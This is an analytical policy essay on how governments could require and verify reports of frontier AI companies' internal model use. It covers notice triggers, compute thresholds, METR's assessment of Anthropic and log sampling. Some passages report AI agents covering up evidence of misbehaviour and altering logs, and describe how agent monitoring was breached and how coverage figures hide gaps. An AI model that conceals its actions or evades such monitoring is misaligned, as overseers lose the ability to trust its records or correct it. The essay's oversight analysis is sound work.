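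The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican in the House, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment. Officials could then learn of a new model without waiting for a quarterly summary. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation could also require companies to keep "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". This could include a legal minimum for the review rate in the example above, and a fall from 20 to 8 percent might then be a violation. However, most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, and a company could deploy several generations of models internally in that time.

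Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, which is too late to govern internal use. A model could spend months helping to train its successor before the developer applied for approval, and a model that never left the company would apparently not need it.

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July as H.R. 9925, and the bill has changed since then. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the July version, which would have required any developer above 10^26 operations to report a loss of control within 72 hours, even if nobody was hurt, and to state whether internal use was involved. That version would probably have covered the break-in at Hugging Face, which fell outside California's definition.

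For routine information about internal use, the bill relied more on outside auditors than on reports to the government. Rep. Lori Trahan's office collected reactions to the July bill in *What They're Saying*, where Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment welcomed third-party evaluation as a way to get "actual insight into labs-as-entities and their internal deployments". Trahan's revised version still relies on private verification organisations. It is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards.

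An older Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of September 2025, would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy and bar developers from deploying an advanced system unless they took part. Like the MONITOR Act, it focuses on deployment, so it is poorly suited to models that only the developer's staff use.

The current Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to introduce their bills again.

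### Trade secrets and stolen filings

A report on internal use that showed a sudden shift in computing power might reveal a company's research strategy to competitors, or a new training run long before release. It might also lead competitors to automate their own research faster, which is why Stix and colleagues would tell the public very little.

Charnock and colleagues reply that developers can publish rounded figures, delay some facts and give the rest to a regulator in confidence. They also point out that companies already disclose a lot voluntarily. OpenAI has said its researchers used Codex, its coding tool, to monitor and debug the training of new Codex versions. Anthropic reported that staff who used Claude Mythos Preview felt about four times as productive on average. If companies can publish such facts when they are flattering, trade secrecy is a weak reason to withhold similar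 facts from a regulator.

A confidential filing could also be stolen. If every frontier developer sent one office a description of its monitoring, a single theft could reveal how to evade all of it. Delaney and colleagues would describe defences against malicious employees in a separate confidential annex. They also advise developers who redact the public version to consider that a misbehaving AI system might read it.

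Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes a better way to handle the most sensitive material. Developers would send figures to the government but keep the underlying records, and give examiners secure access to them when needed. The figures would be less useful to a thief than a description of how the monitors work, though an insider who learned that nobody examines 92 percent of code changes might be tempted to exploit that gap.

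Even when reports are confidential, a company may stay silent because it fears how the regulator will react. Charnock and colleagues admit this and reply that developers benefit from finding weaknesses early. That is true of weaknesses the developers intend to fix, but it is less persuasive when a fix would slow down research, and a regulator most needs to know about those cases.

### The burden, and the missing measures

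Reports take time to write, and some of the tests behind them are expensive and hard to run reliably. Charnock and colleagues expect most of the cost to come at the start, when a company must list its internal models and set up a reporting process. Later reports could reuse existing test results and documents. This is plausible, but they did not estimate the staff or money involved. Delaney and colleagues would also limit the work by tying the length of each report to how much the risk has grown.

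The cost is unlikely to be a serious problem for companies that spend at least $100 million a year on training. Frequent deadlines could do more harm, because internal models change constantly. Charnock and colleagues concede that a duty to report every significant change could lead developers to rush their reports or fill them in badly.

The objection about measurement is harder to answer. In a critique of another proposed federal framework, the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that experts have no agreed way to evaluate loss of control or AI's ability to improve itself. It adds that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, the government still had not settled on a definition of a reportable incident.

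Simple figures such as computing share avoid part of this problem, because companies can count the computing power a model uses without agreeing on how dangerous the model is. But someone still has to define "autonomous". If an engineer starts an AI agent in the evening and glances at its results the next morning, one company might count the night's work as autonomous and another might count it as supervised. The blueprint leaves these measurement rules to the regulator. Until the regulator writes them, figures from different companies would not be comparable, although each company's trend would still be informative if the company kept to one definition.

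### Should federal rules replace state ones?

The bills' sponsors have given up much of their earlier attempt to override state law. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a June 2026 discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Representative Erin Houchin, a supporter, argued that a patchwork of fifty state laws would put America behind China, MeriTalk reported. Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO union federation, replied that preventing states from acting was unacceptable.

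The July bill limited the override to transparency, audits and incident reporting. These are the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws, so even the narrower override would have displaced much of what those states require. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked Congress not to replace strong state laws with weaker federal standards. By December, none of the three main proposals would have overridden stronger state laws, according to Hashim and colleagues.

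The existing laws on internal use are few and similar, and Delaney and colleagues show that one report could satisfy several of them. This weakens Houchin's complaint about a patchwork but doesn't fully answer it. Under the Americans for Responsible Innovation blueprint, a developer that met a federal duty would also satisfy any state duty covering the same conduct, if the federal duty was at least as protective. That would remove most duplicate paperwork and still let states require more.

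If Congress does return to a broader override, its timing will matter. AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, wants state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements are ready. If a bill with an 18-month start-up period cancelled California's law on the day it passed, the state would stop receiving internal-use summaries at once, and federal officials would receive nothing in their place until that period ended.

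## What should trigger a notice?

Unlike a plant closure, internal use of an AI model often has no definite start date. A researcher might try a new model on a few programming problems. Her colleagues start using it too, someone connects it to the company's code, and someone else lets it launch training runs overnight. A few months later the team relies heavily on it, though nobody decided to deploy it. Kwon and Casper point out that in such a case, laws built around a single moment of deployment have no event to trigger them.

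A developer can choose to create that moment, as Anthropic did when it held a review before giving staff access to Claude Mythos Preview. A law can't rely on every developer doing this, so it has to name an event, number or date that triggers a notice. The best-known candidate, the amount of computing used in training, misses some of the strongest models on the market.

### Three gaps in the current rules

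In January 2026, Kwon and Casper compared the EU's rules, the California and New York laws, and a federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. They found three gaps: the scope is unclear, the checks are fixed while the systems change, and regulators cannot know whom to ask.

The scope is unclear because these laws treat research and deployment as separate stages, while a model that helps to train its successor does both. The California and New York laws don't define "extensively", which could mean many hours, many staff or heavy reliance on a model's output. Kwon and Casper read the EU's AI Act more broadly than its research exclusions suggest. Article 3(11) covers putting an AI system into service for the company's "own use", and Recital 97 treats a model as being on the market once its developer builds it into a system that goes into service. Staff normally use a model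 through a system with tools and data connections, so on this reading the Act would cover most models in regular internal use. This argument is untested and rests partly on a recital.

Checks at fixed points fail when the system keeps changing. A developer might assess a system in January, then retrain it daily and connect it to new tools throughout February. By March it could be far more capable, although no single change seemed large enough to report. One assessed model can also split into several versions for different teams, and each version then changes separately.

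The last gap is that a regulator needs facts about a company's models to show that the company falls under the law, but often has no right to demand those facts until it has shown this. The federal bill would let the Department of Energy ask developers for code, training data and model weights, but the department could go for years without knowing that it should ask a company that never released its model. New York's registration rule shows which companies to ask, but not which models they run. California's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI, but only after a series of incidents, as CBS News reports in *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* (2026).

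This gap is probably smaller in practice than on paper. Few companies can afford to train the most capable models, so an official could write to all of them. It is much harder to find out which unreleased models they have and how they use those models.

### Five possible triggers

The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* lists some sensible tests for the definition of a frontier developer: a developer should be able to tell early whether the definition covers it, the answer should be simple to work out, and outsiders should be able to verify it. These tests work equally well for a trigger, but none of the five main triggers passes them all and also tracks danger closely.

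| Trigger | A notice is due when | Main advantage | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Training passes a set number of operations | The developer can predict it before training starts | It misses capable models that needed less computing |
| Capability test | A model reaches a set score | It measures what the model can do | The score depends on how the developer runs the test |
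| Calendar date | A set period ends | A missing report is obvious | The news may be months old, or there may be none |
| Material change | The system has changed by more than a set amount | It follows the system as it develops | Many small changes can each stay under the limit |
| New permissions or tasks | A model gains access or takes on work that appears on a list | It tracks what the model could damage | Developers can relabel work, or grant broad access at the start |

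### Training compute and the 10^26 line

California and New York set the threshold for a frontier model at 10^26 computing operations, including those used for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers.

This threshold can miss models that advance the frontier. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. The totals are not low because they leave out reinforcement learning. Anthropic has clarified that its figures include it, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong.

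A developer could have an older model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and a newer, more capable one trained with better methods and only 0.8 × 10^26. The older model makes the company a frontier developer, but the newer one is not a frontier model, and California's internal-use summary concerns only the risks of using frontier models. The summary could therefore leave out the newer model and still comply with the law, even if that model were doing most of the company's AI research.

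The California law may still cover Anthropic, because one model above the threshold is enough for a company to be covered, and "most" does not rule out such a model. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the LessWrong discussion, thinks Anthropic's largest models may well be above the threshold.

The statement also doesn't settle anything about unreleased models, which matter most for internal use. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes three of them on Kaplan's charts, dated August, September and November 2026. The November model scores well above Anthropic's best public model. The charts plot performance, so they don't show whether any of the three crossed 10^26.

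Other developers may also need more computing power to get the same result. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish believes his company trains more efficiently than its rivals but says it cannot see their figures, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

McCandlish also argues that the Hugging Face incident fell outside regulation because the rules rely on the threshold. That may be right, but California's requirement of actual harm would probably have excluded the incident even if the models had exceeded the threshold.

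The disclosure weakens one of the main arguments for compute thresholds, that outsiders can check them. Developers usually keep their training figures secret, and outside estimates of Anthropic's figures were too high. Nesov had guessed that the Claude Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 operations, and now thinks some of the Opus models were probably below 10^26. An official who relied on such estimates would have wrongly classed those models as above the threshold.

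Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold to 10^25, where the EU already presumes that a model is highly capable. This would cover the newer model in the example, but any fixed threshold goes out of date. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given ability every year, they would offset a tenfold cut in a little over three years. A lower threshold also covers more models that pose little danger. Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that a threshold can cover too many models or too few.

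The California Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. It stopped accepting public comments on June 1, six months before Kaplan's disclosure, but it can still take the disclosure into account because the law requires it to consider recent developments.

Moving the computing threshold matters less if it decides only which *companies* must report. A company above the threshold would then report on every model it used for certain kinds of work, however little computing each had needed. This would cover both models in the example. It would still miss a company that had only ever trained efficient models, so the law would need a second criterion, such as annual spending on AI development.

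### Capability tests

A law could instead require a notice when a model reaches a set score on a direct test of dangerous abilities. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says developers typically assess whether a model could help to make weapons of mass destruction or automate sophisticated cyberattacks.

A model's test score depends on how much computing it may use while it works on the problems. *More compute, more capability*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that tests with modest computing limits understate what models can do in cybersecurity. Suppose a model solves 45 percent of the tasks under a tight limit and 60 percent under a generous one. If notice is due at 50 percent, the developer can avoid it by choosing the tight limit. The law would have to set the limit and also require the test, since developers could otherwise avoid notice by not testing.

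Tests can also become too easy. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a LessWrong essay, discusses companies that use test results to argue that a model's risk stays below some level, and suggests testing models on problems that nobody has yet solved. An easy test is less of a problem for a trigger, because a model that gets everything right has clearly passed the threshold. But once every new model passes, the trigger no longer separates the models that deserve attention from the rest.

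In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested including pretraining loss in a set of limits that developers would agree not to cross for the time being. This loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, and a low enough loss could also trigger a notice. Developers already record it and can use it to forecast how strong a model will be, so the notice could come early. Kaplan points out that pretraining loss takes no account of reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to write code and solve science problems, so this trigger would miss a model that became dangerous during that stage.

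Developers could also manipulate this measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, say that a company could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would presumably predict ordinary text badly and so look weaker than it was. They still consider the measure harder to game than a developer's written argument that its model is safe.

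### Dates, and small changes that add up

If reports are due on fixed dates, the authority knows when one is missing. If a notice is due only after some event, the lack of one may mean that nothing happened or that the developer didn't report it. California gives up much of the advantage of fixed dates by letting developers propose their own schedules.

Notices tied to a date can come late, so several laws and proposals also require reports of material changes. Americans for Responsible Innovation, for example, wants these filed within four days. Under the EU's Code of Practice, giving a model new tools or more computing power while it runs may call for an updated report, but the developer judges whether the change has materially undermined its earlier safety argument. California also lets the developer decide when a model has changed enough to require disclosure, though the developer's published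 framework must explain how it decides.

Whether a notice is due depends largely on what the developer compares the system with. In a purely illustrative case, a system improves by 3 percent a week on some agreed measure, and a notice is due when it has improved by 10 percent.

| Week | Gain since last week | Total gain since the start | Gain since the last notified version | Notice due under the last comparison? |
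|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 3% | 3% | No |
| 2 | 3% | 6% | 6% | No |
| 3 | 3% | 9% | 9% | No |
| 4 | 3% | 13% | 13% | Yes |
| 8 | 3% | 27% | 13% | Yes |
| 12 | 3% | 43% | 13% | Yes |

If the developer compares each version with the previous week's, the gain is always 3 percent and no notice is ever due, even though the system is about 43 percent better after 12 weeks (1.03^12 ≈ 1.43). If the developer compares each version with the last one it reported, notices are due in weeks 4, 8 and 12. With only a quarterly report, the regulator would first learn of the improvement in week 13, when the total gain had reached 47 percent.

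The rule must also count a system as the same one if it is split or renamed. Otherwise a developer could stop at 9 percent, call the next version a new product and start again from zero. WARN guards against a similar trick by adding together layoffs within 90 days, although its one-third rule exempts some very large layoffs.

A single percentage is a simplification, because a model may get much better at finding software flaws while its average score barely changes. A regulator would need separate limits for the few abilities it worries about most. The regulator can already check each developer's published framework to see which earlier version the company compares a new model with, and object if it is last week's.

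### New permissions and tasks

A model can become more dangerous without improving if someone lets it change the code that trains its successor. Kwon and Casper therefore suggest basing duties on what a system does. They would look at whether the organisation relies on it for consequential work, and whether it can access sensitive infrastructure or runs with fewer safeguards than usual. They concede that regulators would struggle to verify a company's answers.

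Permissions are easier to verify than the rest of that list. A company normally has to change a setting before a model can edit training code or start a training run, and its computers can log the date of the change. That gives gradual internal use something close to a closure date. The list of permissions that trigger a notice would have to be short, and a notice would be due only the first time a model got each one, because staff may grant routine access many times a day.

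Developers could get round this in two ways. They could give a new model every permission on its first day, in which case one notice would have to describe them all. Or they could keep the model's own permissions narrow but let it instruct another model with wider permissions. A good rule would count everything a model can reach, including through other systems.

Tasks are harder to define. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose a definition of work that makes AI more capable, so that the computing used for it can be capped. They insist that the definition must still hold when companies relabel their work, and that reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to apply it. The simplest definition that meets both conditions covers everything an AI company does. They prefer a narrower one, so that safety research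 can continue under the cap, but would rather include harmless work by mistake than miss work that speeds up AI. This is also a good principle for notices from frontier developers, since one unnecessary notice does little harm.

Some of the necessary records already exist. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and where its computing power goes. A developer that can publish these figures could also tell a regulator when one of them passes a set level.

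Kwon and Casper mention a limit on the total computing a model uses while it runs, which could trigger a notice when a model gradually comes into daily use without any new permission. If a notice were due after one million chip-hours, a pilot that keeps 500 chips busy would reach the limit in 83 days, and a company-wide rollout on 20,000 chips would reach it in about two. The developer could not avoid the limit by calling the work research. The limit would not help if a model did something dangerous in its first hour, so it can only supplement a list of permissions.

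### A trigger for ordinary employers

A principle that suits a handful of frontier developers would leave a labour department with too many notices to review. Suppose an employer uses 20 AI products and each supplier updates its product every month. If every update triggered a notice, that employer would send 240 a year, and 10,000 similar employers would send 2.4 million. Officials would have little chance of spotting the few that mattered. Training compute would not work as a trigger either, because an employer rarely knows the figure, and the insurer's scoring software could treat staff unfairly even if it took very little compute to train.

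Kwon and Casper wrote about AI developers, but their question about what a system does is also the right one for employers. The insurer should have to give notice when its software gets a new purpose, covers a new group of staff, collects a new kind of data about them, or starts to act without a person checking the result. If managers have used the scores only for coaching and now want to use them to set bonuses, that is a material change even if the software is the same. The supplier's routine updates would not require notice.

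Each of these events has a date, and staff or their works council can usually see whether it happened. They are therefore better triggers than the weight an employer says it gives an AI tool's score. New York City's hiring law relies on that stated weight, which lets employers decide for themselves whether the law applies.

Ignoring updates is risky because a supplier can change how the software scores people without telling anyone. The insurer may not know what changed, but it can monitor the results. Suppose a new notice is due when the share of staff rated as poor performers moves at least two percentage points from its level at the last notice, which was 5 percent. Three updates raise the share to 5.6, then 6.3, then 7.1 percent. The third update makes a notice due, even though no single update added more than one point.

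Even this rule can miss a change that doesn't affect the total. The share of poor ratings might stay at 5 percent while more of them go to people with a regional accent. The insurer probably doesn't record accents, so no numerical trigger would detect the change. Colleagues who compared their scores might notice it first.

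## How can a regulator check what it is told?

Even when the trigger for notification is well designed, the organisation that sends a notice holds nearly all the evidence behind it. If a frontier developer reports that its staff reviewed 8 percent of the code changes its AI agents made, a regulator can compare that figure with last quarter's, but it cannot tell whether the reviews took place without the developer's records.

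The most useful test of this problem so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. It also suggested that Anthropic's public risk report in August could have been more informative about the acceleration. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so the public has to trust METR's account rather than Anthropic's.

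### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR's study of Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal figures on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. It took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free, mostly to analyse the data. METR called its access, which included forecasts for a future model, "unprecedented" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026).

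Anthropic could still turn down individual requests. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR also relied on Anthropic's own test scores for unreleased models, because it neither asked for nor received access to try the models itself. One of the most useful facts METR obtained was the date each model became available to most employees. A regulator could ask for that date in every filing and check it against login records.

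METR's estimates compare the pace of improvement since October 2025 with the pace between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement, for well-specified tasks | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |
| Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
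| The same index under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| An analysis that includes other developers' models | 1.4 times |

METR suggests that the figure in the last row may be low because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, or because the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively guesses AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October, and is more confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave those answers very little weight. How fast staff do their own work is different from how fast the company progresses overall, since an engineer who sets up an experiment in an hour may still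 wait days for the result.

The terms of the assessment let Anthropic redact any non-public information. They allowed METR to disclose any redactions and say whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. Anthropic told METR that it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss and, as Brinsa reports, admitted that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

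### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In its public August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a more tentative private version given to METR, Anthropic put its central estimate at just under two and thought that estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

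The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at about that pace. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic crosses it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and can plausibly attribute the increase to AI. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In early November Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration, and on November 10 it said it had met it, based on what it expected from future models.

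Anthropic's public sentence was not clearly false, since 1.97 is less than two, so a law against false statements would probably not have covered it. The public version left out how close the estimate was to the threshold and how unsure the company was of that estimate. A regulator could fix much of this by requiring a developer to give its central estimate, its range and the threshold together.

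METR (2026) found a different kind of fault in Anthropic's February risk report. It judged that the evidence did not adequately support the report's conclusion, partly because the report relied on a small and poorly framed staff survey. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but based on other evidence. A reader with only the summary would have struggled to notice the miscounted answer, which is a good reason to let someone see the raw data.

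None of this shows that developers generally understate what their models do. Anthropic invited METR in and shared the private wording, so it may well be more candid than companies that have done neither. METR's estimate is uncertain enough that "less than two" could be right. Because Anthropic decided which requests to grant, the exercise can't show whether METR would have caught a company trying to deceive it.

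Heavy redaction is also avoidable. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the AI agents they use internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, the companies withheld nothing else that was important to its conclusions.

### Four figures a notice could include

Anthropic and OpenAI already publish some figures on how they use AI in their own research. The table lists the three measurements that Anthropic has proposed, followed by how often OpenAI's agents complete research tasks unaided, which OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026). A regulator could make all four compulsory, but some are easier to check than others.

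| Figure | What an examiner could check | How a developer could distort it |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of research | Whether an independent person would classify a sample of the work the same way | Splitting or merging tasks |
| Oversight of agents | Whether the monitoring catches deliberate attempts to evade it | Counting an action as overseen when nobody could have stopped it |
| Allocation of computing power | Job logs and suppliers' bills | Labelling work that makes models more capable as safety research |
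| Tasks completed unaided | Task logs, and the result of running some tasks again | Giving the agents easier tasks |

Anthropic said in September that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). A figure like this depends heavily on what counts as one task. Suppose a company logs 100 tasks and AI leads 26 of them. If the company splits each of those 26 in two, AI leads 52 of 126, or 41 percent. If it merges them in pairs instead, AI leads 13 of 87, or 15 percent. A developer might split AI-led tasks to impress investors, or merge them to stay under a regulatory threshold. Weighting each task by the computing power it used would make splitting and merging much less effective.

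Outsiders can test oversight directly by trying to get past it. METR's *Updates* record that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's agent monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. A similar exercise at OpenAI, with someone from the research group Redwood Research, also found new weaknesses. The percentage of agent actions monitored would not have exposed these problems, because it is 100 percent whenever software watches every action, no matter how much the software misses.

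Computing power is probably the easiest of the four to audit. Computers log the jobs they run, and where a developer rents its machines, the supplier's bills provide a second, independent record. The labels on jobs are harder to check than the total computing power used, so an examiner would need to look at what some of the jobs marked as safety research actually did.

These figures could also help to settle a live dispute about METR's findings. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which progress in AI software is proportional to research labour and the computing power available for experiments:

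progress ∝ labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

If AI doubles the effective amount of labour and nothing else changes, progress speeds up by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.46. To double the speed of progress, the company would also have to double the computing power it gives to experiments. Tadepalli argues that a company with faster researchers would have every reason to do that, and calculates that AI's share of the acceleration then falls from METR's 80 percent to under half. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute, which is different from computing power for experiments. The exponents are a guess, though Tadepalli says the conclusion does not depend on this exact equation. An examiner with Anthropic's job logs could at least find out how much computing power for experiments had grown.

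OpenAI's figure needs the most care. Its agents completed an estimated 23 percent of the tasks staff gave them in March that would take a person two to four hours, and 46 percent in October. But staff choose which tasks to hand over, and they presumably get better at choosing. The agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs and 25 percent of the time at writing code that serves models to users. If a company gave its agents equal numbers of both, the average success rate would be 52 percent. If it switched to three monitoring tasks for every coding task, the average would rise to about 66 percent with no improvement in the model. An examiner could allow for this by testing each new model on the same set of old tasks, provided the developer had not trained the model on them.

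### Records and random samples

All of these checks depend on records that nobody has altered or deleted. At a frontier developer, the AI agents themselves could do either. METR warned in October 2026 that agents are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and said that companies should protect their monitoring tools as they would critical security systems. A record-keeping rule should therefore require developers to store logs where the agents cannot change or delete them.

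An examiner cannot read every entry in those logs, but a small random sample can reveal errors. Suppose a filing relies on a log that records whether a person reviewed each of 5,000 code changes, and 5 percent of the entries are wrong. The chance that 20 randomly chosen entries are all correct is 0.95^20, or about 36 percent, so an examiner who checks 20 entries has about a 64 percent chance of finding at least one error.

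| Share of entries that are wrong | Chance of finding an error in 20 checks | In 60 checks | In 300 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 45% | 95% |
| 5% | 64% | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 10% | 88% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

Twenty clean checks are therefore weak evidence that a log is accurate, while 300 are fairly good evidence that errors are rare.

An examiner can do better by checking the entries that would help the developer if they were false. If the log marks 400 of the 5,000 changes as reviewed, and all 250 wrong entries are false claims of review, then more than 60 percent of those 400 are false. Checking three of the 400 at random would find at least one false entry about 95 percent of the time.

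The examiner has to pick the log entries, and should do so only after the developer has filed. Sampling from the log can't find a change that nobody logged, so the examiner should also pick changes from the code and look for them in the log. Even then, random checks are a poor way to find a single dangerous event. If one change in 5,000 was sabotage, a sample of 20 would include it only 0.4 percent of the time.

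### Who does the checking

A resident examiner can notice things that no sample would contain, such as a team using a model that does not appear in any filing. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. By mid-October Anthropic had begun giving a METR team this access and was also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

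Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some AI company employees. Gyges thinks that rules like those for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR.

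The complaint about independence is only partly fair. METR is funded by donations, takes no money from AI companies and refuses gifts from frontier developers' employees, although it does accept free use of their models. An audit firm is normally paid by the company it audits. The complaint about authority is much stronger. A developer can let a voluntary arrangement lapse after an unwelcome finding, an option a bank does not have with its supervisor. Government evaluators of the kind the SAFE AI Act proposes would not have that weakness, but they would need METR's expertise.

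OpenAI's agreements with outside evaluators show how much the terms matter. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the agreements the company signed on November 16 with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns from talking to staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a point, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

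Under that last set of terms, a formal confirmation puts the company's name to a specific claim, which would make the company easier to penalise if the claim proved false. But much of what an examiner learns comes from engineers' passing remarks, and OpenAI can keep those out of print unless Apollo finds other proof. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but objects that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

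Whistleblowers can tell an examiner which records to open, and penalties for false statements give managers a reason to check a filing before they sign it. SB 53 includes whistleblower protections and penalties for false statements, with the gaps already described. Neither works well without some inspection, because an employee may not see the final filing and a regulator can't penalise a falsehood it never discovers.

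### Confidential or public?

On November 27, 2026, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, wrote to Anthropic about the METR report and asked for an unredacted copy. A week later White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused, saying the redacted material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day that Anthropic's reasons for not publishing the full report did not justify refusing to share it in confidence with a parliamentary committee, and asked for a copy by December 11.

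Byrne's argument is stronger. Anthropic says it is concerned that competitors will read the material, but a confidential copy would reach them only if someone leaked or stole it. That risk is real. In a security update, METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models in March and probed its systems in May, trying to reach internal data through a connection it had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got nothing sensitive. Under strict rules for its own staff, METR (2026) also sorts information into six levels of secrecy and refers to unreleased models by codename. A parliamentary committee or a small state office would need comparable protection before it collected such files from every developer.

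Safety can also be a reason for secrecy. If the redacted pages explain how Anthropic made its research faster, publishing them could help other companies do the same. This argument could still be right even though it suits Anthropic, which would also lose a commercial advantage by publishing.

However, keeping a filing confidential excludes the readers most likely to find its mistakes. Tadepalli could challenge METR's 80 percent figure only because METR had published it and some of the reasoning behind it. Because New York's hiring audits were published, state auditors could catch problems that the city had missed. Even Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had not seen the unredacted assessment when she wrote about it.

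Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, also argues that talk of auditing may be premature. An auditor normally compares a company's claims with an agreed standard, but there is no agreed way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Researchers need to see evidence and argue about it before such standards can exist. This problem affects claims about a model's intentions more than simple facts such as computing power, which an examiner can already verify in private.

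A developer could combine the two kinds of filing by publishing its main figures and sending the evidence to the regulator. It would also state publicly what it had withheld and whether its conclusions depended on that material. METR's assessment already comes close to this. The regulator should also see both versions of any report, as METR did for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). It could then object if the public wording was more reassuring than the private wording, as it was in Anthropic's August report.

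### How many people it takes

*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Singer and colleagues, explains the reasoning behind California's law, SB 53. The state lets companies design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose evidence, and expects public bodies to test their claims. This approach aims to avoid a choice between acting early, which may entrench bad rules, and waiting, which may leave people exposed to serious harm. The paper concludes that California still has to strengthen its system for evaluating and assessing AI. This understates the problem, since SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no express power to ask a developer a follow-up question about its internal-use summary.

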